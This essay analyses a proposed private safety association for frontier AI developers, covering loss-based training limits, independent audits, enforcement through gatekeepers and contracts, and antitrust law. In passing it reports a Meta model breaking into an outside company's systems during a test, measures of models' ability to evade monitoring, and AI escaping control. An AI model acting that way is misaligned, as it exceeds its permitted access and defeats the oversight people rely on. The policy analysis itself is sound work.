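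Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. During pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token. To score it, testers take the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. Its perplexity was therefore about 2.7, so its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

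Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other benchmarks have become obsolete. But outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures, because the company tested its models on its own internal source code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it, and would need the raw pretrained model, which customers don't normally get.

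Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes them.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic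 has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The remaining drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so its loss is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A company could cheat more subtly by only shrinking those probabilities. If tokens with a Z made up 1% of the test and the model cut their probabilities by a factor of 10²⁰, its loss would rise by 0.46. A model with a true loss of 0.5 would then look about as weak as GPT-3.5.

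Auditors might catch this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out its full capabilities. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained its models to predict several tokens at once, since the company might have good reasons for either change. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because a flawed standard can be improved, but they want a reasonable third party to rule on it. Pachocki's post does not name a third party.

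Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to verify. METR needed deep access to one company to study how much AI sped up research there, and was still uncertain afterward. Perplexity may be most useful as a trigger for closer audits.

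### Who pays, and who may publish

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It depends on donations, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it asked for about $5 million for each main area of its work in 2026. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Commercial auditors will presumably expect a fee, and under the Joint Commitment each company chooses its own auditor.

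Refusing the company's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs the company to give it access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. On LessWrong, an online forum that carried *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates air crashes, which does not need an airline's invitation.

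The terms of publication have varied from one review to the next.

| Review, 2026 | What the evaluators saw | The company's rights | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Could redact anything not already public | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment risks, October | Only the company's internal report | Could redact any part or block publication | Nothing |
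| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Extensive private data | Could redact anything not already public | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the harshest terms, yet Anthropic cut nothing from it. The November terms were better because METR had won the right to disclose that cuts had happened. But METR had also seen much more, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed details that could help other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but a secretive company could give the same one.

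Anthropic let METR disagree with it in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can't see all of the evidence behind the disagreement, so they have to trust METR.

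SAFA could improve on this by charging every member a fee, choosing the auditors itself and keeping the unredacted reports where competitors can't read them. Members would have to agree in advance to let the auditors in, including after an accident, because an auditor who needs permission for each visit has reason to stay on good terms with the member.

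## What could be done to a developer that broke the rules?

Suppose SAFA's auditors found that a member had trained a model it had promised to postpone. SAFA could fine or expel the company, but a company that expected to earn billions from the model could pay the fine, or leave and keep the model. Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have no law to keep an expelled member out of the business, so it would need help from a gatekeeper, a company that controls something developers can't do without.

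### Who could cut a developer off?

Cloud companies have the strongest hold over developers that rent their computers. Amazon and Google could stop an Anthropic training run by closing the company's account. They also run online marketplaces where businesses buy AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, four times their share in 2023.

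A cloud company that used this power would hurt itself financially. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however little computing power it uses. If either company cut Anthropic off, it would probably lose whatever Anthropic had not yet paid, and its stake would fall in value.

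Google would also be punishing a competitor, since it sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses. People would suspect it of wanting Anthropic's customers if it cut Anthropic off, and of protecting its investment if it did nothing. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that such conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Nobody could cut Google off in the same way, because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

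Chip makers have less power over developers. Nvidia could refuse new orders, but the chips it has already delivered would keep working, and a developer could turn to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. Chinese developers increasingly have their own suppliers. Nvidia has also invested heavily in its customers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, reports that Nvidia held $99 billion of other companies' shares in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. It had put nearly $50 billion into frontier laboratories, including a $30 billion commitment to OpenAI.

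An analyst quoted in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Punishing a large developer would hurt Nvidia in the same two ways.

Other suppliers have a financial stake in Anthropic. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists seven chip and cloud companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom, one of the seven, is also paying Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, whose interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. That gives Broadcom a reason to want Anthropic to sell as much as possible.

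Investors could refuse to provide new money. They can't easily vote for safer conduct at Anthropic, whose seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's share filing, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company is profitable, but with bills of that size it may well need its investors again, and they could then attach conditions. Rijo reports that Google can already tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A similar clause could require a clean safety audit before each payment, though investors have so far had more reason to ask for revenue.

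App stores could do less. Apple and Google could remove an app, but people could still reach the model through a website, and business customers would hardly notice. Removal would have no effect on a model that a company used only for its own research. Google also distributes its own AI apps through its store.

Of the gatekeepers, insurers have the best reason to enforce the rules, since they lose money when a company they insure harms somebody. They could charge more after a bad audit or refuse cover, and the nuclear utilities' insurer received INPO's evaluations for similar reasons. But a developer doesn't need insurance to train a model, and one with $131 billion in cash can pay for most accidents itself. Insurers also try to avoid covering losses that could bankrupt them, and those losses matter most here.

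Large customers could refuse to buy from a developer that failed an audit, as the clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord had to drop factories that refused repairs. Most customers own little or nothing of the AI companies they buy from, but a boycott would still be hard for them because they have built their work around particular models and would mostly be protecting other people. The clothing brands acted only after the Rana Plaza collapse, under pressure from unions and the public.

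### How browser makers punished two certificate issuers

Web browsers provide the clearest case of private gatekeepers punishing powerful companies. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. If Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, people who visit the websites of that authority's customers see a full-page warning instead, which makes its certificates almost worthless without any court action.

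The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree on minimum standards. In January 2017, a post on a public discussion list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, drew attention to suspicious certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* reports that the investigation began with 127 wrongly issued certificates and grew to 30,000, a figure that Symantec disputed. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time that their security was poor.

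Google planned the removal in steps to give websites time to replace their certificates. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in spring 2018 and the rest that autumn. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Symantec (2017) announced in August 2017 that it would receive about $950 million and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares. Symantec had paid $1.28 billion for the business in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. It may have recovered most of its money, depending on what the DigiCert shares were worth, but it lost control of a business it might otherwise have kept.

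Entrust was next, when Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would block new Entrust certificates from November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and Entrust's unkept promises to improve. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust, as Nelson notes in *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (2025), a post on the blog of DigiCert, which was hoping to win Entrust's customers.

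In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the forum's rules and said that its attempt to correct the mistake had caused further errors that did not affect security. It tried to keep its customers by selling certificates backed by another issuer. Entrust (2025) announced in January that it had sold its public certificate business to another rival, Sectigo, for an undisclosed sum. By September, Sectigo (2025) had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

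The browser makers risked little in either case. They did not depend on the issuers for income. One company's certificates are also much like another's, so a website owner could buy a replacement from dozens of other firms. Google issues certificates itself.

The browser makers still hesitated to remove Symantec. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) recounts that after earlier violations Symantec only had to record its certificates in a public log, and that the browser makers planned its removal after another year of non-compliance. Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, called the final plan significantly milder than Google's original announcement. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the removal as a consensus among the browser makers. If one browser had blocked a major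 issuer alone, its users might have blamed the browser when their bank's website stopped loading.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement that cloud marketplaces sell only models with a SAFA-approved audit. This would put a large share of Anthropic's sales at risk, and a delisting would be easier to phase in than a loss of computing power. But a business that has built its software around one model must rewrite and retest that software to switch, which is much more work than replacing a certificate. The marketplaces would also lose their fees on each sale, and Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A certificate issuer that no browser trusts has nothing left to sell to the public, but Anthropic could go on selling directly to customers and training new models.

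Entrust had no independent tribunal to appeal to. In its announcement, Google described its conclusion that continued trust was no longer justified as "our opinion". An AI developer with a far larger business at stake would be much more likely to sue.

### The strongest contract developers could sign

Developers would depend less on gatekeepers if they put up money before anybody broke a rule. A strong contract between them might contain these terms:

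1. Before starting a training run above an agreed size, a developer pays a deposit to a neutral bank. The bank returns the money when auditors confirm that the developer kept the rules.
2. Each kind of breach costs a sum fixed in advance, so nobody has to prove how much damage it did.
3. Arbitrators with technical advisers decide disputes. One of them is always on call and can order a halt within days.
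4. A body representing the public signs as a full party. It can bring a case, receive the damages and veto changes to the rules.
5. A developer that wants to leave must give two years' notice, and the bank holds its deposit until then.

The outside signatory matters because the companies might all want to relax a rule at the same time. If only they had rights under the contract, they could agree to drop a safety test and nobody could object. Unions prevented this in the Bangladesh Accord by signing it. American and English courts can also let people enforce a contract they didn't sign if the parties intended that, but signing removes doubt about whether they can.

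Courts would probably support much of this. The bank could pay out as soon as the arbitrators ruled, so the winner wouldn't have to chase the loser's assets abroad. If a company ignored an order to stop, the others could ask a judge to enforce it. Judges generally find it easier to enforce a promise not to do something than to make a company carry out a complicated task, so the contract should say "will not train" instead of "will act responsibly".

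The fixed sums are more vulnerable because American courts generally enforce a sum that reasonably estimates the expected loss but refuse one meant to punish. Rivals could estimate the sales they would lose to a developer that jumps ahead. The danger to the public is not a loss to any of the companies, and it's very hard to price.

English law is more willing to enforce such terms. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed by almost an hour in a free car park. The operator had lost no money, but the judges accepted that it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces and that £85 was not out of proportion to that interest. Developers that wanted the contract to be enforceable should therefore probably choose English law, though a deposit of several billion dollars would be much harder to justify on the same reasoning.

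Competition law is a greater threat, because a joint promise to hold back products looks like a cartel restricting supply. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to design unsafe structures, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. A rule that every model must pass the same test before release has a fair chance of surviving, since it leaves the companies free to compete. A joint pause is much riskier legally, although it might protect the public more. Arbitration wouldn't avoid the problem, because courts in the EU can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with competition law.

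Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, and that most measures to do so are pointless unless the whole industry adopts them. A company that meant this should welcome a contract binding its rivals, but that doesn't show it would keep the contract afterwards.

### When the next round may never come

Where courts won't enforce a promise, companies keep it only if they would lose more by cheating than they would gain. A theorem about merchants by Milgrom and colleagues gives a condition for this. In their model, honest dealing is worth 1 to each side, while a cheat earns α and the victim loses β. Merchants stay honest if the discount factor δ is at least as large as both β/(1+β) and (α−1)/(1+β).

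If α is 9 and β is 8, a developer that secretly breaks a joint pause gains nine times what it would earn by keeping it, and both fractions equal 8/9, or about 0.89. These values of α and β are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

A cloth merchant could expect to see his competitors at the next year's fair, but an AI developer might not get another round. Suppose a round is one generation of models, and each round carries a 20% chance that one company's lead becomes decisive, meaning that its rivals can never hurt it again. A developer then has at most an 80% chance of being able to gain from cooperating in the next round. Its δ is therefore at most 0.8, even if it is perfectly patient about money. That is below the 0.89 needed for cooperation, so the developer cheats.

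Harsher punishment doesn't help. The harshest in this game is permanent breakdown, in which everybody races forever after a single breach. Nothing can be harsher, because a developer can always avoid a loss by breaking its own promises too. An honest developer earns 1 in every round, for a total worth 1/(1−δ), while a developer that cheats earns α once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating if 1/(1−δ) is at least α, which means δ must be at least (α−1)/α. With α at 9, this is 8/9 again. At a δ of 0.8, honesty is worth 5 and cheating is worth 9.

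The agreement could survive with different numbers. If the chance of a decisive lead were below about 11% a round, δ could be high enough. If cheating earned 4 instead of 9, the threat of permanent breakdown would deter it at any δ above 0.75. If cheating still earned 9 but each company lost 3 a round in a race, perhaps because accidents would bring lawsuits and frighten customers, the threshold would fall to 8/12, or 0.67, and the companies would keep the agreement despite the 20% risk.

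Anthropic's filing is evidence for the opposite view, if Mowshowitz reads it correctly. According to him, the company's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to. A company that believes this has reason to treat any round of competition as the one that could decide the outcome.

Merchants who refused to deal with a cheat mostly harmed him, but developers who punish a cheat by racing also endanger the people the agreement was meant to protect.

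The calculation so far assumes that the others always learn about a breach. Now suppose that auditors detect a breach with probability p, and that cooperation ends for good if they do. A developer that cheats gains an extra α−1 immediately, but with probability p it loses all its future honest profits, which are worth δ/(1−δ). Cheating is unprofitable if pδ/(1−δ) is at least α−1, so δ must be at least (α−1)/(α−1+p).

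| Chance that auditors detect a breach (p) | Lowest δ that works when cheating earns 2 | Lowest δ that works when cheating earns 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Poor detection makes even a modest gain from cheating hard to resist. With a 20% chance of a decisive lead each round, a developer that could only double its profit by cheating would still cheat unless auditors caught at least a quarter of breaches. Drug tests at major championships have probably caught a much smaller share of doping athletes.

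Deposits can make up the difference, but only if detection is good. If cheating earns 9 and δ is 0.8, a cheat gains 8 and risks future profits worth 4. If auditors catch every breach, a deposit worth four rounds of honest profit is enough to deter cheating. If they catch one breach in ten, the deposit must be worth 76 rounds. No company would put up that much, and a judge would probably call it a penalty. Better auditors would therefore strengthen the contract more than bigger fines would.

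### Harm that nobody can undo

All these sanctions apply after a breach, which is good enough when a merchant delivers bad cotton and money can fully compensate the buyer. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people will have copied them before any arbitrator can rule. Damages could not reverse a pandemic started with a model's help, and if an AI system had escaped human control, there might be nobody able to collect damages.

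A company also can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, and a bad enough disaster could cost more than that. Once a possible loss is big enough to bankrupt a company, a loss ten times bigger gives its owners no further financial reason to be careful.

Rules can be enforced before any harm occurs, when a company trains a model or is about to release it. The American nuclear regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant because operators were asleep on duty, although no reactor had melted down. An AI contract could likewise make it a breach to start a large training run without a deposit, skip a required test or publish weights before an auditor had approved them. An arbitrator could rule on any of these breaches without predicting a catastrophe. A developer can withdraw a model it offers through its own website but not one whose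 weights it has published, so auditors would need to be strictest before weights are published.

Governments are only beginning to act at these stages. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what the country's AI regulation lacks, including a power to order a halt, controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A private contract with such terms would fill gaps in British law.

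A drawback of early rules is that some companies would pay large sums for skipping a test on a model that turned out to be harmless. They would argue in court that nobody had lost anything. The English car park ruling would help the other side, because it allows a charge that protects a legitimate interest even when the breach caused no loss.

Arbitration may also be too slow. In the Bangladesh Accord cases, the arbitrators took about a year just to decide that they could hear the unions' claims. Developers now release several generations of models in that time. The contract could require a company to halt as soon as somebody complained, but rivals could then use complaints to delay each other. To discourage this, complainants could put up a deposit too, and lose it if the complaint was frivolous, with an exception for the body that represents the public.

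A company that thought it was weeks from a decisive lead might ignore the order and forfeit its deposit. At that point only whoever controls the computers could stop the run. For Anthropic that would often be Amazon or Google, both of which own part of the company. Google controls its own computers, so no other company could stop its run.

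## Who would write the rules, and who would accept them?

Deposits and halt orders can only enforce the rules as written, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write SAFA's first rules. They understand frontier models better than almost anyone else, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also compete with the companies that those rules may later cover.

### How insiders win without bribing anyone

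The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied three private rule-makers in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). One is the London board whose accounting rules companies use in more than a hundred countries. The others are ISO and the IEC, which together produce about 85% of international product standards. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in several countries on whether they got what they wanted from these bodies.

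Companies had influence when they heard about a proposal early and their national representatives took a single position. Their country's economic weight explained little. In product standards this favoured Europeans, because a country such as Germany has one organisation that collects its companies' views and takes them to ISO, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies. American companies often learned of a draft after the committees had settled the main choices, and then had to pay to redesign their products. Americans had the advantage in accounting, where the United States has a single strong rule-maker.

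A start-up that SAFA invited to comment on a finished draft would be at the same disadvantage as those American manufacturers. Outsiders might not even be able to tell who had asked for which rules. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, partly because even long-established standards bodies publish very little about who proposes and drafts their standards.

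Mattli and Ngaire Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that for rules to serve the public instead of the industry, the forum that makes them has to be open, with fair access and public procedures. People outside the industry also have to keep pressing for change, which takes information, organised allies and an idea of what to demand.

| | Outsiders press little or briefly | Outsiders press hard for a long time |
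|---|---|---|
| Closed forum | The industry gets the rules it wants | The industry keeps control but makes concessions |
| Open forum | The industry wins anyway, because nobody else turns up | Rules can serve the public |

On this account, SAFA belongs in the top right corner for now. Public pressure is strong. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But three companies are designing the forum in private. If public attention faded after a quiet year, the companies could easily withdraw their concessions.

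### Weak rules and rules that burden rivals

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, has complained that the White House pledge is too weak. He wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated it, and that it had no penalties or timeline (Khanna, 2026). The companies have since agreed to dates, but the pledge still has no penalties.

Companies can also use private rules to restrain only their competitors. In 1980, a private fire-safety association was about to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities copied into law. American makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Nobody had broken the association's rules, but a plastic-pipe maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme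 Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

An AI rule could have the same effect without a packed meeting. Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. If the small company left the market and half its customers moved to the large one, the large one would gain $50 million a year in sales, more than its audits cost. The large company could sensibly support the rule even if the audits did not improve safety.

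A rule is easier to judge if we know what the developers who wrote it had to give up. Large developers give up almost nothing by requiring documents they already keep, so that rule could be too weak to restrain them and still hurt a start-up. The founders of a rule system would give up a great deal if they agreed to delay their own next models.

A rule that benefits the companies that write it may still be right. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, and would restrict open-weight developers most. But it might also be the most useful safety rule, since a developer can't recall published weights. It therefore matters whether anyone else could test the companies' reasons for a rule.

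### Meta, Nvidia and the smaller developers

In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told *The New York Times* that tightly controlled development by the leading laboratories would stifle innovation and mean "abandoning our values", according to ANI's *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026). He doubted that the world should rely on one benevolent superintelligence and wanted everyone to have their own. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he also argued that even a month's delay could risk America's lead over China.

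Zuckerberg made his case to President Trump by telephone in the week of 17 August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he asked Trump to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach to the proposed regulator, not to scrap it. Such a regulator would not regulate much, so Meta's critics can accuse it of wanting weak rules, just as its supporters accuse its rivals of wanting burdensome ones.

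Jensen Huang of Nvidia has objected for longer. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and he argued that developing AI in the open was safer. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said that. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so it would lose sales if rules reduced the number of developers, and more if all of them slowed down. Huang may still be right that a few companies should not decide who else is careful enough.

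Smaller developers had already seen how this could happen. In August the White House agreed on a testing framework with the largest companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan reports that developers may hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The framework seems to cover closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. An earlier presidential order had allowed the tests to be classified and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

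Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers some trouble, but they fear that customers will prefer models the government has examined. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

The complaints came from both sides of the debate over regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Neither had seen the framework, so they could not check whether it was too weak or too strict.

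### Would covering only the strongest models be enough?

The founders answer that they want to regulate very few companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI differed over how much power the government should have but agreed on regulating only the small class of models that could create catastrophic risk. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis also proposed that the standards body's board include independent experts and people from the open-source community. He meant that board for an organisation under federal oversight. The reported plans for SAFA do not settle who would have seats.

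A narrow target answers the worry about costs, at least at first, because a university group or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model would pay nothing. How long this lasts depends on how SAFA sets the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, cheaper computing will bring more developers above it every year, including small ones. If SAFA covers only the best few models at any time, small developers will stay exempt, but a model as dangerous as today's leading models will escape testing in two years because stronger ones will exist.

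The fixed line is better for safety, since a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor overtakes it. The fixed line would require a fund for small developers' audits, and the large members could easily afford to pay for it.

The definition of "frontier" may already draw the line in the wrong place. According to 李, Meta would probably fall outside it at first, but in August the company disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access. A definition that leaves out such a model looks more like a compromise with Zuckerberg than a judgement about risk.

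Exempting small developers also can't stop customers from expecting audits. A hospital choosing a model may well treat a SAFA audit as a mark of quality and its absence as a warning, even if SAFA exempted the model.

### When a safety agreement is also a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn a bare agreement to restrict output without considering its benefits. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, which makes it hard to count safety benefits to third parties.

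Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body could coordinate a slowdown if tests uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four paying AI subscribers sued the four men's companies.

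Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, because subscribers would get a worse product for their money. They do not mind if each company slows down by itself. This is a plausible description of the law, but as a policy it would allow only unilateral restraint, which companies keep abandoning.

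The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that an essay and some replies amounted to an agreement, a problem they would not have with a SAFA contract.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies need not wait for one. Both positions have some merit, because sharing a safety test carries much less legal risk than a joint delay. But legal uncertainty can block even lesser forms of cooperation. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes company lawyers who won't let their researchers contact counterparts elsewhere because the law is unclear. It adds that the barrier may be higher for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews.

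Antitrust law also protects smaller developers. The plastic-pipe company won its case under the same statute the subscribers are using. A waiver broad enough to let the three founders do anything in the name of safety would take away a start-up's best legal recourse if SAFA's rules turn out to be a way of shutting it out.

### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to solve this in July with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law.

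Companies could exchange information and help each other, in good faith, to deal with a listed risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. Before a joint delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval.

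The bill's fairly broad list of risks covers theft or dangerous use of AI by hostile states, help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers AI that escapes its operators' control and AI that improves itself in ways likely to cause any of these dangers, so the bill would reach the loss-of-control cases that most worry SAFA's founders. The list omits bias, fraud and lost jobs.

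The exemption applies only if the agreement exclusively serves the safety purpose, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of it serving any other. Companies would raise the exemption as a defence after being sued, and they would have to prove their good faith. A joint delay nearly always has commercial effects, such as letting the company in second place catch up, and a plaintiff would search internal emails for evidence that someone had noticed these effects. Cautious lawyers might therefore still advise against an agreement.

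The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. Since the list includes dangerous AI development by hostile states, an administration could argue that an American pause would increase those risks by helping China. Companies could not be sure that a pause would remain legal from year to year.

Two gaps make the bill a poor protection against capture. It expressly forbids boycotts and price-fixing in its information-sharing provisions but does not repeat the ban for joint delays. A court would probably not accept a plan to deny a rival computing power as a safety measure, but the text should rule it out. The Justice Department would also have to keep the notices secret, so three companies could agree to hold back a technology that a billion people use while only government lawyers knew the terms. Publishing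 a shortened notice would fix much of this without helping hostile states.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented the bill mainly as a way to keep American technology from China. The American Institute of Physics page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Opposition grew after Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether companies seeking both more regulation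 and an antitrust exemption were sincere. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### European law

An American exemption would not apply in Europe, where the founders all sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause in training closely fits that description. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

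The European Commission has punished an agreement about technical development before. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. AI developers would say their case is different because they were holding back a dangerous technology, while the carmakers held back one that would have helped the public. But competition officials have reason to distrust any group of rivals that claims a slower pace is best for everyone.

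The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more lenient toward standards bodies. An agreement on a standard will normally be legal if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the standard on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. SAFA could choose to meet the first three conditions, but meeting the fourth would turn its rules back into voluntary pledges.

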